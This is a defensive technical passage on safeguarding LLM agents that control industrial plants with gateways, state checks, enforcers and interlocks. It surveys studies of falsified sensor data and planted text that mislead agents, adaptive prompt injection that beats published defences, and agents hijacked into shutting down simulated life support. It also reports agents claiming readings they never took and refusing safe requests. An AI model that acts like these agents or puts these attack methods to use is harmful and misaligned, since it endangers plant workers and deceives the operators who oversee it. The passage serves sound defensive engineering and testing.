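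The attacker must know H, which is usually hard to obtain, and must be able to alter the right meters, though a small number may be enough. In simulations of a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, the researchers could usually set one chosen quantity to a false value by altering 10 meters. Recent work such as *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) studies attackers who lack the grid's model and can write to only some of its sensors. Their task is harder because their false readings must stay consistent with the genuine ones.

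Few syrup factories run a state estimator, but a program might well compare the tank's level with its inflow and outflow. An attacker who controls all three readings can keep them consistent, as in the substation. The comparison can help detect false readings if one reading comes from a separate instrument over a separate connection.

### LLM agents given false readings

There are few tests of how LLMs respond to falsified plant data. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) used a conventional program to track German electricity demand and an LLM to explain the program's actions to an operator. For ten steps they added 600 MW to the demand reading, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 MW. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote 30 explanations during those steps, and none included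 any doubt about the data. One described the false increase as a routine rise in demand.

The test was hard for the models because the false change was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity and the prompt told them to focus on practical implications, "not the math". Raval and colleagues tried only one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. They also found that text in a metadata field attached to the readings could steer the explanations, so a data feed that looks purely numeric can still carry planted text.

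*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as agents that decided whether solar plants on a simulated local grid could export more power without pushing the voltage over its limit. An attacker falsified the solar plants' data, which in real grids often passes through vendors' cloud services. The attack was nearly invisible because a local grid has few spare meters to check a false reading against. It typically raised the bad-data statistic by 0.9, while an alarm would have required a rise of about 30.

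The agents could also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter, and they usually did so without being told. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, while a simple script that trusted the official estimate approved all 174. But the agents were cautious even with genuine data, releasing only 68 to 76% of the power that was safe to release.

Xia then added a note from the company managing the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. There were only three failures in 87, and all the models came from one developer. Still, the planted text weakened the agents' main protection against planted numbers, which is a good reason to remove free text even when the readings might be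 false.

Errors in the plant's own records also led to violations, with no attacker involved. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three parallel circuits), the agents caused violations in 5 of 69 unsafe requests. In the inventory, a "trusted" table is one that outsiders can't edit, but it can still contain mistakes.

Data that deceives the agent can also deceive a program that checks its commands. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can add text to everything the agent reads but cannot alter the simulator that tests its commands, so the test result doesn't depend on whether the model has been deceived. Xia removed this assumption by giving a checking program the same falsified data as the agent, and the program approved 95% of unsafe requests. A version that also took readings from up to four smart meters approved 3.1%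 of unsafe requests, but it refused 22% of safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the voltage limit.

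## Checking permitted commands against the state of the plant

Taukoor and colleagues use the example of a light curtain to show that the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous the next. A light curtain is a set of light beams across the opening of a machine, and the machine has to stop when somebody reaches in and interrupts a beam. The machine's rules allow "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" while the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but forbid it while something interrupts the curtain, because the speed must then be zero.

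A command gateway that checks only wording and range will forward this command whether or not an arm is in the machine. Distinguishing the two cases requires a state check, which tests a proposed command against the plant's rules and its current measured condition. The speech-controlled spray-coating machine described earlier had no such check between the model and the PLC.

### Why the command alone cannot settle the question

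Taukoor and colleagues give a short proof that no filter can do this job from the command alone. Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict on command c when the machine is in state s. For the speed command, with s₁ for a clear curtain and s₂ for an interrupted one:

σ(c, s₁) = allow, and σ(c, s₂) = deny

A filter that reads only the command is a function f(c). It receives the same c both times, so it gives the same verdict both times, and that verdict is wrong in one of the two states. Guessing doesn't help either. If the filter allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and right in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct verdicts out of two is therefore:

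q + (1 − q) = 1

The proof applies to a grammar, a range check, a language model of any size, and a person who approves commands without looking at the plant. It covers only commands that should be approved in some plant states and rejected in others. A fixed command set already excludes requests that are wrong in every state, such as heating syrup to 400 °C, and most of the commands it permits depend on the state.

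### The paired-state experiment

To measure how much the missing information matters, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Each pair had one command and two machine states that called for opposite verdicts. In one pair, the command was "Switch the heater on" and the tank was at either 40 or 92 °C. In another, the command set the mixer to 350 rpm and the tank was either 50% or 5% full. A model got credit for a pair only if it gave the right verdict in both states.

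Four open-weight models judged every case five times, and the most frequent answer counted. They first saw the command alone, then with the machine's rules, and finally with both the rules and the current readings.

| Model | Pairs solved from the command | With rules | With rules and readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
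| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without readings were luck, since the model had received two identical prompts and its answers varied between repeats. Adding the readings made a correct answer possible, but Llama 3.1 still denied 94% of the cases. When the researchers swapped the readings within each pair, the other three models correctly reversed their answers on about as many pairs as they had solved before, so they were responding to the values.

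Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. The full test had 50 cases, of which 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied everything and was right 66% of the time, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right 34% of the time. The larger model's accuracy was nearly twice as high even though neither model could distinguish the cases in any pair.

An ordinary program that applied the rules to the readings solved all 15 pairs. It was almost certain to, because the researchers had used the same rules to decide the correct answers. The result shows that the rules and readings contained enough information to decide, but not that the rules would keep a real machine safe. Still, once an engineer has written a rule, code will apply it the same way every time, whereas the best model got two pairs wrong.

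Taukoor and colleagues also tried two guardrails, which are models that flag potentially harmful text, without giving them any rules or readings. Of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock, Llama Guard 3 flagged none. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. The guardrails did better when the wording revealed the danger. Of 87 commands to bypass a protection, Llama Guard flagged 53 and Granite Guardian 85. An agent behind a fixed command set cannot send such wording, so a text filter at that point would have little to detect.

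The scores are weak evidence of how reliable today's models are. All four models were small and fairly old, and larger current ones would probably make better use of the readings. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and only the filling station's rules came from a real PLC program. The readings were always complete, correct and up to date, and no command ran on real or simulated equipment. But the proof does not depend on any of this, and even a better model could not judge the speed command without knowing the state of the curtain.

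### The state check, step by step

Suppose the syrup tank's agent proposes "open the inlet". After parsing the command, the gateway checks it in this order:

1. **Read the state.** The gateway gets the level, the valve positions and the operating mode from the PLC, never from the agent. It treats a value as missing if it is too old or outside the sensor's range.
2. **Apply every rule.** The inlet may open only if the tank is in filling mode, the outlet is closed and the level is below 80%. One broken rule is enough for a refusal.
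3. **Confirm that nothing has changed.** Immediately before sending, the gateway reads the same values again and repeats the test.
4. **Send the command.**
5. **Verify the effect.** The valve's position switch should show "open" within a few seconds, and the level should start to rise. If not, the gateway stops accepting commands for that valve and calls the operator.

The second step also catches the sequence that separate command lists for each mode missed, in which draining begins while the inlet is still open. A rule that the outlet may open only while the inlet is closed blocks this sequence, because it depends on the inlet valve's measured position rather than the mode's name. Misra and colleagues apply every rule just as strictly in their benchmark, where strong results elsewhere cannot make up for failing a hard requirement.

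The third step addresses a weakness that *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes in LLM agents generally. The situation can change between when an agent checks something and when it acts on the result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that attackers could exploit this gap in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. In a plant, the wait for human approval probably creates the longest gap, so the state check has to run after approval, even if it also ran before.

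A second reading shortens the gap between check and action but does not close it. Two commands can also pass the check on the same reading, for example if the agent opens the inlet just as an operator opens the outlet. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, require the checking program to handle requests one at a time and to allow no outside event between the check and the action. Many software tools can meet this requirement, but it is harder to meet for a tank that keeps filling during the check. A PLC can come closest because it can test a condition and move the valve within the same cycle. The most important rules therefore belong in the PLC as well as in the gateway.

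Some commands are safe when the gateway accepts them but become dangerous later. If the inlet opens when the tank is half full and the level rises by two percentage points a minute, the tank is full after 25 minutes, and the agent has sent no further command for the gateway to refuse. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Amosa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in robots. Its system attaches conditions to each accepted task, including some that must hold throughout the task and some that cause it to be aborted. Similarly, the gateway could monitor the tank level and close the inlet valve at 85%.

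### Runtime enforcement for PLCs

A check that can only refuse commands cannot help when the danger comes from a missing command. In runtime enforcement, an independent program called the enforcer sits between a controller and the equipment and can let a command through, suppress it, or insert one of its own. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, generate such enforcers automatically from written rules. They prove that an enforcer leaves behaviour that obeys the rules unchanged (transparency) and that whatever reaches the equipment obeys the rules (soundness).

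They tested the method on a simulated water treatment plant with three tanks. Each tank had its own PLC, and each PLC had an enforcer on a separate chip with no internet or USB connection. The researchers then replaced the PLCs' programs with malicious ones in five attacks:

| What the malicious program did | Danger | Rule that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requests to close the valve into tank 2 | Overflow | Close the valve in the same cycle as the request |
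| Subtracted 30 from the level reading of tank 2 | Overflow | Request closure whenever the true level is high |
| Opened and closed the valve rapidly | Worn-out valve | No opening and closing within the same 10 seconds |
| Sent rapidly alternating requests to open and close the valve | Worn-out valve | The same 10-second rule |
| Started a pump while its tank was empty | Damaged pump | Keep the pump off while the level is low |

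The original rules did not stop the first attack. They required the pumps that fill tank 1 to stop when it was full, and the second PLC to send the first a request to close the valve when tank 2 was full. No rule required the first PLC to act on that request, so tank 2 overflowed even though every enforcer was working correctly. After the researchers added the missing rule, the enforcer closed the valve itself.

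The second attack shows the value of giving the enforcer its own connection to the plant. The malicious program altered the level reading inside the PLC, but the enforcer had received the genuine reading directly from the plant. The method would not have helped if the attacker had altered the reading at the sensor or in transit, and Lanotte and colleagues exclude both cases.

For an LLM agent, the commands that the enforcer inserts matter most. If a planted shift note persuades the agent to do nothing while the tank fills, a state check has no command to refuse, but an enforcer with a rule about high levels closes the inlet. An inserted command needs as much review as any other, because the enforcer sends it without anyone's approval.

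### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture switches to a different controller, whereas an enforcer corrects individual commands. Its designers wanted a safe way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better production process because the last change to its PLC code had halted production. With Simplex, engineers can run new software on a live system while an older, simpler controller is ready to take over.

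*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to this family of methods, describes a system with two controllers. The plant normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified. A simple, verified controller can bring the plant back to safety. A monitor checks for an approaching violation, and decision logic selects which controller's output reaches the equipment.

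The decision logic only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the complex controller's command. If so, it accepts the command, and otherwise it rejects it. It does not have to determine whether the command is the right one, which *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) notes may be impossible.

Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller developed for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the Boeing 747. The elaborate controller should fly the aircraft only in states where the secondary one could keep it stable. Sha's other example is a pump that lets a patient in pain press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Much the same applies to an LLM agent that reads shift notes, so the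 plant has to be safe whatever the agent does.

At the syrup tank, the agent would be the complex controller and a short PLC program would be the simple one. Suppose the current batch spoils above 70 °C and the simple program shuts off the heating when it takes over. The heat already in the jacket could warm the syrup by another 3 °C, so the program can save the batch only if it takes over at 67 °C or below. If the decision logic checks the temperature once a minute, and the syrup can warm by 1 °C in that time, it has to switch to the simple program at 66 °C.

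The less the engineers can establish about the remaining heat, the less freedom the agent has. If they could establish only that it adds no more than 8 °C, the switch would have to come at 61 °C, and the agent could not run a recipe that needs 65 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for mobile robots. It lets the system choose between several verified controllers at run time, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

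Simplex guarantees safety only if the simple controller and the decision logic themselves run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. A fault or intruder in the complex part must not be able to reach them. *S3A* (2012), which adapted Simplex to defend against malware, therefore placed them on a separate chip. For plants without a formally verified fallback, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the simple controller. It uses this approach to prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

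Simplex has been tried much less with language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such methods to controllers that fail through faulty reasoning or by not following a protocol as an open question. *Large Language Models in the Loop* adds that researchers have barely analysed whether a plant stays stable when an LLM triggers mode changes. If an agent repeatedly pushes the tank to the limit, loses control and regains it, the switching alone could wear out equipment. The simplest precaution is to let only an operator hand control back to the agent.

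### Four small steps to 80 °C

A state check that tests each command separately, against the plant's state at that moment, can still pass a harmful sequence. Suppose the syrup is at 60 °C and the gateway lets a single command change the temperature target by at most 5 °C. The current batch tolerates at most 70 °C, but the command list allows targets up to 80 °C because other recipes need them. If a misled agent asks for 65, 70, 75 and then 80 °C, the gateway passes all four commands, because each is on the list and changes the target by only 5 °C.

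A limit on the rate of change seems to solve this. Let the gateway add up all the increases in the previous 60 minutes and refuse any command that would bring the total above 10 °C:

| Time | Target requested | Total increase in the past hour | With the rate limit | With a 70 °C ceiling as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 65 °C | 5 °C | Allowed | Allowed |
| 9:05 | 70 °C | 10 °C | Allowed | Allowed |
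| 9:10 | 75 °C | 15 °C | Refused | Refused |
| 10:01 | 75 °C | 10 °C | Allowed | Refused |
| 10:06 | 80 °C | 10 °C | Allowed | Refused |

The rate limit holds the target at 70 °C for only the first hour. It restricts only how fast the agent can change the target, so an attacker who waits can still reach any temperature on the list. The tank also needs a temperature ceiling for each batch, which the gateway takes from the batch record and the agent cannot change. If the record is missing, the gateway should use the lowest ceiling of any recipe.

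Checking the agent's commands against a temperature ceiling does not catch a target left over from the previous batch. If one batch runs correctly at 80 °C and the next tolerates only 70 °C, the old target will spoil the new batch even if the agent sends no command. The PLC should therefore reset the target whenever a batch begins.

The rate limit also has to count changes over the preceding 60 minutes. If the gateway instead resets the count at each full hour, the agent can raise the target twice at 9:58 and 9:59 and twice more at 10:00 and 10:01, reaching 80 °C in three minutes.

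Rate limits are useful even with a ceiling, because they give an operator time to notice a mistake and they stop damage that no single reading would show. When the malicious program in the water plant rapidly opened and closed the valve, the level in tank 2 stayed within its normal range, so checking the level would have missed the attack. A limit of perhaps six speed changes an hour would similarly protect the syrup tank's mixer.

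Approvals raise a related problem, because an agent might use one approval several times. Gu and Zhu represent each approval as a mark that a command uses up. If no approvals exist at the start, the number left is:

approvals left = approvals given − commands executed

The number can never fall below zero, so every execution needs its own approval. A stored note that an operator has approved "drain" does not ensure this, because a program can read the note repeatedly. The method can also tie an approval to one object, so an approval for batch 12 would not work for batch 13.

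Their method also accounts for events that the gateway cannot refuse, such as a test result or a person's decision. It marks every forbidden state, then every state from which such an event could lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The gateway refuses any command that would enter a marked state. Suppose the laboratory can reject a batch of syrup at any time. If nothing can interrupt draining once it starts, the gateway must block draining until the result arrives. If the gateway also controls a second valve before the packing line, draining can begin earlier. Gu and Zhu similarly conclude that an agent can release software safely only if the checker can still refuse a step after the release has begun.

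When a command is refused, an LLM agent receives an error and may try something else, whereas a conventional controller cannot carry out the blocked action. Gu and Zhu prove that a checker that refuses as little as possible at each moment can cause far more refusals over a whole task than a stricter one, because it lets the agent take steps that lead to further refusals. A misled agent could also keep trying commands until one passes. Suspending the agent after a few refusals in a row and calling the operator can limit this.

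The paper's guarantees cover a model of the task, and they apply to the real system only if the model matches it. If a checker's data swaps tank 1 and tank 2, or doesn't show that the laboratory has rejected a batch, the checker can approve a harmful command without breaking any of its rules.

### When the rules or readings are wrong

Critics can fairly object that nobody will write down every rule a plant needs. The overflow in the simulated water plant supports this objection, since three researchers using a formal method missed a rule in a plant with only three tanks. The proof of soundness did not reveal the omission because it covered only the rules already written.

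A rule about results covers more cases than a rule about causes. Engineers can't list every reason the tank might overflow, but a rule that closes the inlet at 85% works whether the cause is a planted instruction, a lost minus sign or a fault nobody has thought of. They can also have the gateway refuse commands in any combination of mode and readings they haven't analysed, and they can try to defeat the rules in a simulator before relying on them. The rules can't directly check a condition that the plant doesn't measure. If no sensor detects sugar burning on the heated wall, a rule can only guard against it indirectly, for instance by requiring the mixer to run while the heating is on.

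Sensors are the other weak point. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which treats guardrails for AI agents as a control problem, notes that an agent never observes the true state of the world directly, only what its sensors report. The same is true of a state check, so falsified readings can mislead both. Sensors that nobody has tampered with also have some error. If the level sensor can be wrong by up to 3 percentage points and the true level must stay below 80%, the gateway should refuse to open the inlet at any reading of 77% or more. To catch larger errors, the gateway can refuse when two separate instruments disagree.

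The rules for missing data have to differ between commands. If the level sensor fails while the tank is filling, a gateway that needs a valid level reading for every command would also refuse to close the inlet. The gateway should allow the inlet to be closed without a level reading, but not opened. Engineers need to decide this for each command, since even a stop command can do harm in some processes.

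### What is left for the model to do

The plant still needs a language model because the rules that decide which commands are safe usually leave a choice. Suppose the tank is in mixing mode at 60 °C, it is full enough for any mixer speed, and the only other restrictions are the 5 °C step and the 70 °C ceiling. Three temperature targets pass the check (55, 60 and 65 °C), together with nine speeds, "hold" and eight reasons to escalate. The model can therefore choose from 21 of the 31 messages for this mode, and the state check does not assess which of them would improve the syrup.

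Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Sha illustrates this with sorting. A small program can quickly confirm that a list is in order and that no item has changed, however complicated the program that sorted it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) divides the work similarly when a process plant develops a fault. LLM agents plan the recovery, and fixed checks then test the plan against the interlocks, the operating limits and the behaviour of the process. If a plan fails, the system prompts the model for another. If none passes, it falls back to a safe action.

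Some tasks don't need an agent. If the rules and readings leave only one sensible command, such as closing the inlet at 85%, the PLC should send it. Writing the state check is a good way to find these tasks. An agent is useful when several safe commands remain and the choice depends on something that is hard to put into a rule, such as an unusual combination of alarms.

### Why interlocks and the safety system stay separate

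A single fault can disable both the state check and the interlocks if engineers cut back on interlocks because the state check is good, or run both from the same program so that they have only one set of rules to maintain. Suppose the state check wrongly passes one dangerous command in 100, and the interlock fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail about once in 100,000 dangerous commands. But if both depend on one level sensor that sticks at a low reading one time in 2,000, both will fail at least that often, which is 50 times as frequent.

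Shared software can create the same dependence as a shared sensor. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A gateway and a simple float switch would therefore protect the syrup tank better than two copies of the gateway's rule program. Engineers can still derive the gateway's rules and the switch's design from the same reviewed hazard analysis, as long as they build and test the two separately.

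Sha and colleagues' 1995 report divides a plant's conditions into operational states, mishap states that cause damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. Leaving the operational states should trigger a safety device, just as excessive current trips a circuit breaker. This division is useful for arranging the layers. For the syrup tank, the gateway could refuse to open the inlet above 80% and close it at 85%. The interlock in the PLC could close it at 90%, and the safety instrumented system could cut off the supply pump at 95%, using its own sensor and logic. Neither the agent nor the gateway should be able to change or disable the last two limits.

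These protections cannot replace the state check either. An interlock prevents syrup spills, but it usually has no information about the recipe, so it will let a batch spoil at 80 °C. Each trip can also interrupt production and uses up part of the margin before an accident. If an interlock trips after one of the agent's commands, the engineers should treat the trip as a fault in the state check, find the missing rule or bad reading, and keep the agent at the advisory level until they correct it.

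## Testing a restricted agent before and after it goes live

Engineers need to test the gateway, state check and separate interlocks for mistakes. It makes sense to start with the parts they can test completely and leave the language model, whose responses they can only sample, until last. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners recommend quick tests on simple infrastructure first, then tests on realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop (real control hardware connected to a simulated process). They recommend moving the AI system into production for further testing only after these tests.

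### Malformed messages

The gateway test needs no model. A program sends messages to the gateway while a recorder on the control network captures the gateway's output. The program first sends the syrup tank's 35 valid messages, each of which should have only the effect listed in its entry. It then sends thousands of damaged messages, with a field missing or repeated, a number written in an unusual way, an extra character at the end, or text over the maximum length. Further tests cut the connection halfway through a message or restart the gateway while one is arriving.

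The gateway passes if nothing outside the list reaches the PLC. Its log is not enough evidence, because a faulty gateway could record a rejection and still forward the message. Testers cannot try every malformed message, so someone should also read the parser's code, which should be short for a grammar this small. A perfect result shows only that the gateway enforces the list.

### 1,260 cases for the state check

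Engineers can often test the state check in full. Suppose the tank's level and temperature can each be low, normal or high, the guard over the mixer is open or closed, and the mixer's motor is ready or tripped. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Testing 35 messages in each combination takes 1,260 cases, which a program can run in seconds.

Each test case needs a correct answer to check against. If the programmer takes the answers from the rules in the code, the test can show only that the code follows those rules, as in the paired-state study. A second engineer should therefore work out the answers from the hazard analysis. The engineer can settle many cases in groups. For example, any mixer speed above zero is wrong while the guard is open, and that rule settles 144 cases (8 speeds in each of 18 combinations).

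Sorting readings into low, normal and high can hide mistakes at the boundaries. If "high" begins at 80%, the test should include readings just below, at and just above 80%. It should also include lost sensor readings. Adding "missing" as a possible value for all four conditions raises the number of combinations to 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 and the number of cases to 5,040. Combining the original 36 with the three operating modes and four valve combinations instead gives 15,120 cases. A computer can still test these easily, but a unit with thirty on/off conditions has over a billion combinations. Its engineers would have to divide it into parts that don't affect each other, or test a sample of the combinations.

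### Searching for the worst permitted sequence

The state cases test one command at a time. To test sequences, engineers can replace the model with a search program that plays an attacker in full control of it. The program works with the real gateway and a simulated tank:

1. The engineers define harm as a number, such as the highest level reached or the litres of unfinished syrup in the packing line.
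2. The program starts the simulator in a realistic condition and sends permitted commands at various times, including long periods with no command.
3. It records the harm, keeps the worst sequences, changes them slightly and tries again.
4. It repeats the search from other starting conditions.

This is a form of falsification, a search for inputs that make a physical system break a stated safety requirement. Full simulations can be slow, so *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) first trains a neural network or decision tree to approximate the system, then uses that model to guide the search.

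In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) successfully applied the method to real equipment in a small working water treatment plant and a scaled-down distribution network. They trained models on logs of normal operation to predict how the sensors would respond to each setting of the pumps and valves, then searched for settings that would drive a reading out of its safe range. The search reached 27 unsafe states, six of which were missing from a benchmark written by experts. It also found two attacks that the treatment plant's physical consistency checks did not detect. Their attacker could send any command to the pumps and valves and block the PLCs' own commands, so a restricted agent should be able to do less.

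For a small tank, the program may be able to visit every state instead of sampling sequences. Multiplying the 468 combinations of settings by 100 levels, 61 syrup temperatures and three modes gives about 8.6 million states. Trying 35 messages in each state takes about 300 million steps, because the program explores each state once, no matter how many sequences lead to it. The real totals are larger because the state also has to include rate limits and timers.

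The score should reflect the tank's behaviour as well as the commands. PLCBench points out that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process, be overwritten by the control logic, or not be enough to sustain a harmful condition. If engineers confirm a harmful sequence on a realistic rig, that is firm evidence of a fault. When a search finds nothing, the reliability of that result depends on how accurate the simulator is. For example, the search won't find an overflow caused by foam if the simulated syrup never foams.

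### Injected text from attackers who adapt

Tests at this stage include the model. Testers plant text in every field from the inventory of inputs, including fields that engineers believe they have removed, and record whether it reaches the model and what the agent then does. Testers should know how the defences work and be able to revise their text after each failed attempt.

Testing a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks can make it look much safer than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one comparison, an automated search broke 69% of the scenarios, while human attackers together broke them all. A plant should therefore use people as well as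 software for this test.

Two other studies found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), new attacks written for a 2024 Claude model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

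Testers can save time by starting with attack texts that have already worked on robust models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the 13-model competition described earlier, found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

The tests also need to run for a long time. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, had agents run the life support of a simulated lunar habitat through power and flow setpoints. For the first six four-hour shifts, the agents received only truthful data. Planted messages then began to arrive with the data, arguing that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's job. In 70 of the 90 episodes in which an agent shut down life support, it did so before any message had named the equipment.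 A single-task test or a filter for equipment names would have missed these attacks.

Grok 4.7 cut life support in all six episodes when the system prompt described the channel as the agent's own commission, and in none of six when it described the same text as a message from a peer. A plant should test each channel with the exact prompt that will go live, because calling the shift log "instructions from the supervisor" might change the result.

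The harmful command in these experiments was an ordinary setpoint of zero. A search for the most harmful sequence of permitted commands could have found it without any attack text, and a minimum setpoint above zero would have blocked it.

### What a clean result means

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If each had the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no success would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

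p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After n failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is roughly 3/n once n is large, so small tests establish very little. Habdank notes that zero successes in six episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. Even a 1% rate is not reassuring if an attacker can easily keep trying, since a 1% chance per attempt gives an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

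The calculation covers only attacks like those the testers tried. Testing three hundred versions of one planted sentence may reveal little more than testing one. Repeating an attack on the same task has a similar problem. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success. The agent evidently resisted some tasks much better than others, so testers should report results for each task and show the most harmful ones separately.

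A test with no failures is more convincing when there is also a reason to expect none. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an LLM to develop attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The simple formula would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.02%, but it assumes independent attempts, and this attacker learned from earlier ones. A stronger reason to trust the check is that persuading the model doesn't change the code that examines its reply. The same argument applies to a command gateway, although this experiment did not test one.

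### The ADMITBench gates

The ADMITBench framework, which Misra and colleagues released in August 2026, puts each proposed action through five gates:

| Gate | What the evaluator checks | A failure at the syrup tank |
|---|---|---|
| Record integrity | The proposal is complete and refers to real equipment | It names tank 9 |
| Evidence | The data are available, current and consistent with the plant's state | It relies on an hour-old level reading |
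| Hazard | The proposal addresses the relevant danger or passes the decision up | It heats a nearly empty tank without considering scorching |
| Authority and procedure | This agent may take this action now | It drains a batch that only a supervisor may release |
| Consequence | The predicted result stays acceptable for a set period | The tank overflows 25 minutes later |

An action that fails any gate is ineligible and gets no score. Eligible actions get a weighted score, in which authority and procedure count for 20%. Without the gates, an action that scored zero on authority and procedure could still get 80% if it had full marks on everything else.

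The plant profile or evaluator sets the period that the consequence check covers, so a model cannot pass by choosing one that ends before the overflow. The gates use fixed rules and simulations instead of a language model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as raters can be fooled.

The release has two plant profiles, a cooled stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. It has no separate set of adversarial cases and no held-out cases, so developers can tune an agent to the published ones. It doesn't certify anything, but a plant could still adopt the rule that a failed gate gives no score and write a profile for its own tank.

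### Measures that belong together

An agent that never acts will never send a harmful command. The invented results below show why that figure is not enough. The test has 100 situations in which the tempting command would be harmful and 300 in which the agent should send a valid command:

| System | Harmful commands passed (of 100) | Valid commands carried out (of 300) | Valid commands refused | Holds | Escalations | Median time to act |
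|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | Never acts |
| Cautious | 0 | 240 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 seconds |
| Permissive | 4 | 285 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 seconds |

The last five columns cover the 300 situations that needed a command. The system that refuses everything ties with the cautious one on harmful commands, and it looks perfect if a test contains only attacks. CaMeL had a similar result on AgentDyn, where it blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks.

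Testers should look at the circumstances of holds and escalations as well as their totals. Holding may be correct when a sensor has failed but harmful when a tank is filling. Thirty escalations spread over a month are manageable, but thirty in an hour may keep the operator from a real emergency. A correct command can also arrive too late, so the test report should include the slowest response times as well as the median.

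The counts should come from the gateway's and plant's records, because some of Habdank's agents reported readings they had never taken. Testers also need runs without an attack, because harm can occur without one. At least one simulated crew member died in 19 of 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown, because the simulator gives each crew member a small chance of dying at any time. Habdank therefore counted the agents' commands as well as the deaths.

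### Monitoring and retesting

CISA and its partners want logs to identify a live agent separately from ordinary users and machines. An engineer can then tell whether the agent or the operator opened a valve. For each proposal, the log should also record what the agent read, the exact command, the gateway's decision, the readings used to make it, any human approval, and the versions of the model, prompt, command set and rules.

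A monitor can look for sequences that are unusual even though every command in them is permitted. It can flag repeated refusals, a long hold just after the inlet opens, or any pair of consecutive commands that did not occur in normal testing.

A monitor's alarms can easily become a nuisance. Suppose the agent sends 200 commands a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful command but also flags 1% of the good ones. The operator gets about two false alarms a day and one real one every 50 days. CISA and its partners advise owners to know how false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. Such a monitor might send its alarms to an engineer for daily review and alert the operator only for the most dangerous command sequences.

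Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, its settings or the system prompt | Injected text and ordinary work |
| Command set or gateway | All of them |
| Equipment, sensors, recipes or PLC program | State cases, the sequence search and ordinary work |
| A document source or tool | The inventory of inputs and injected text |

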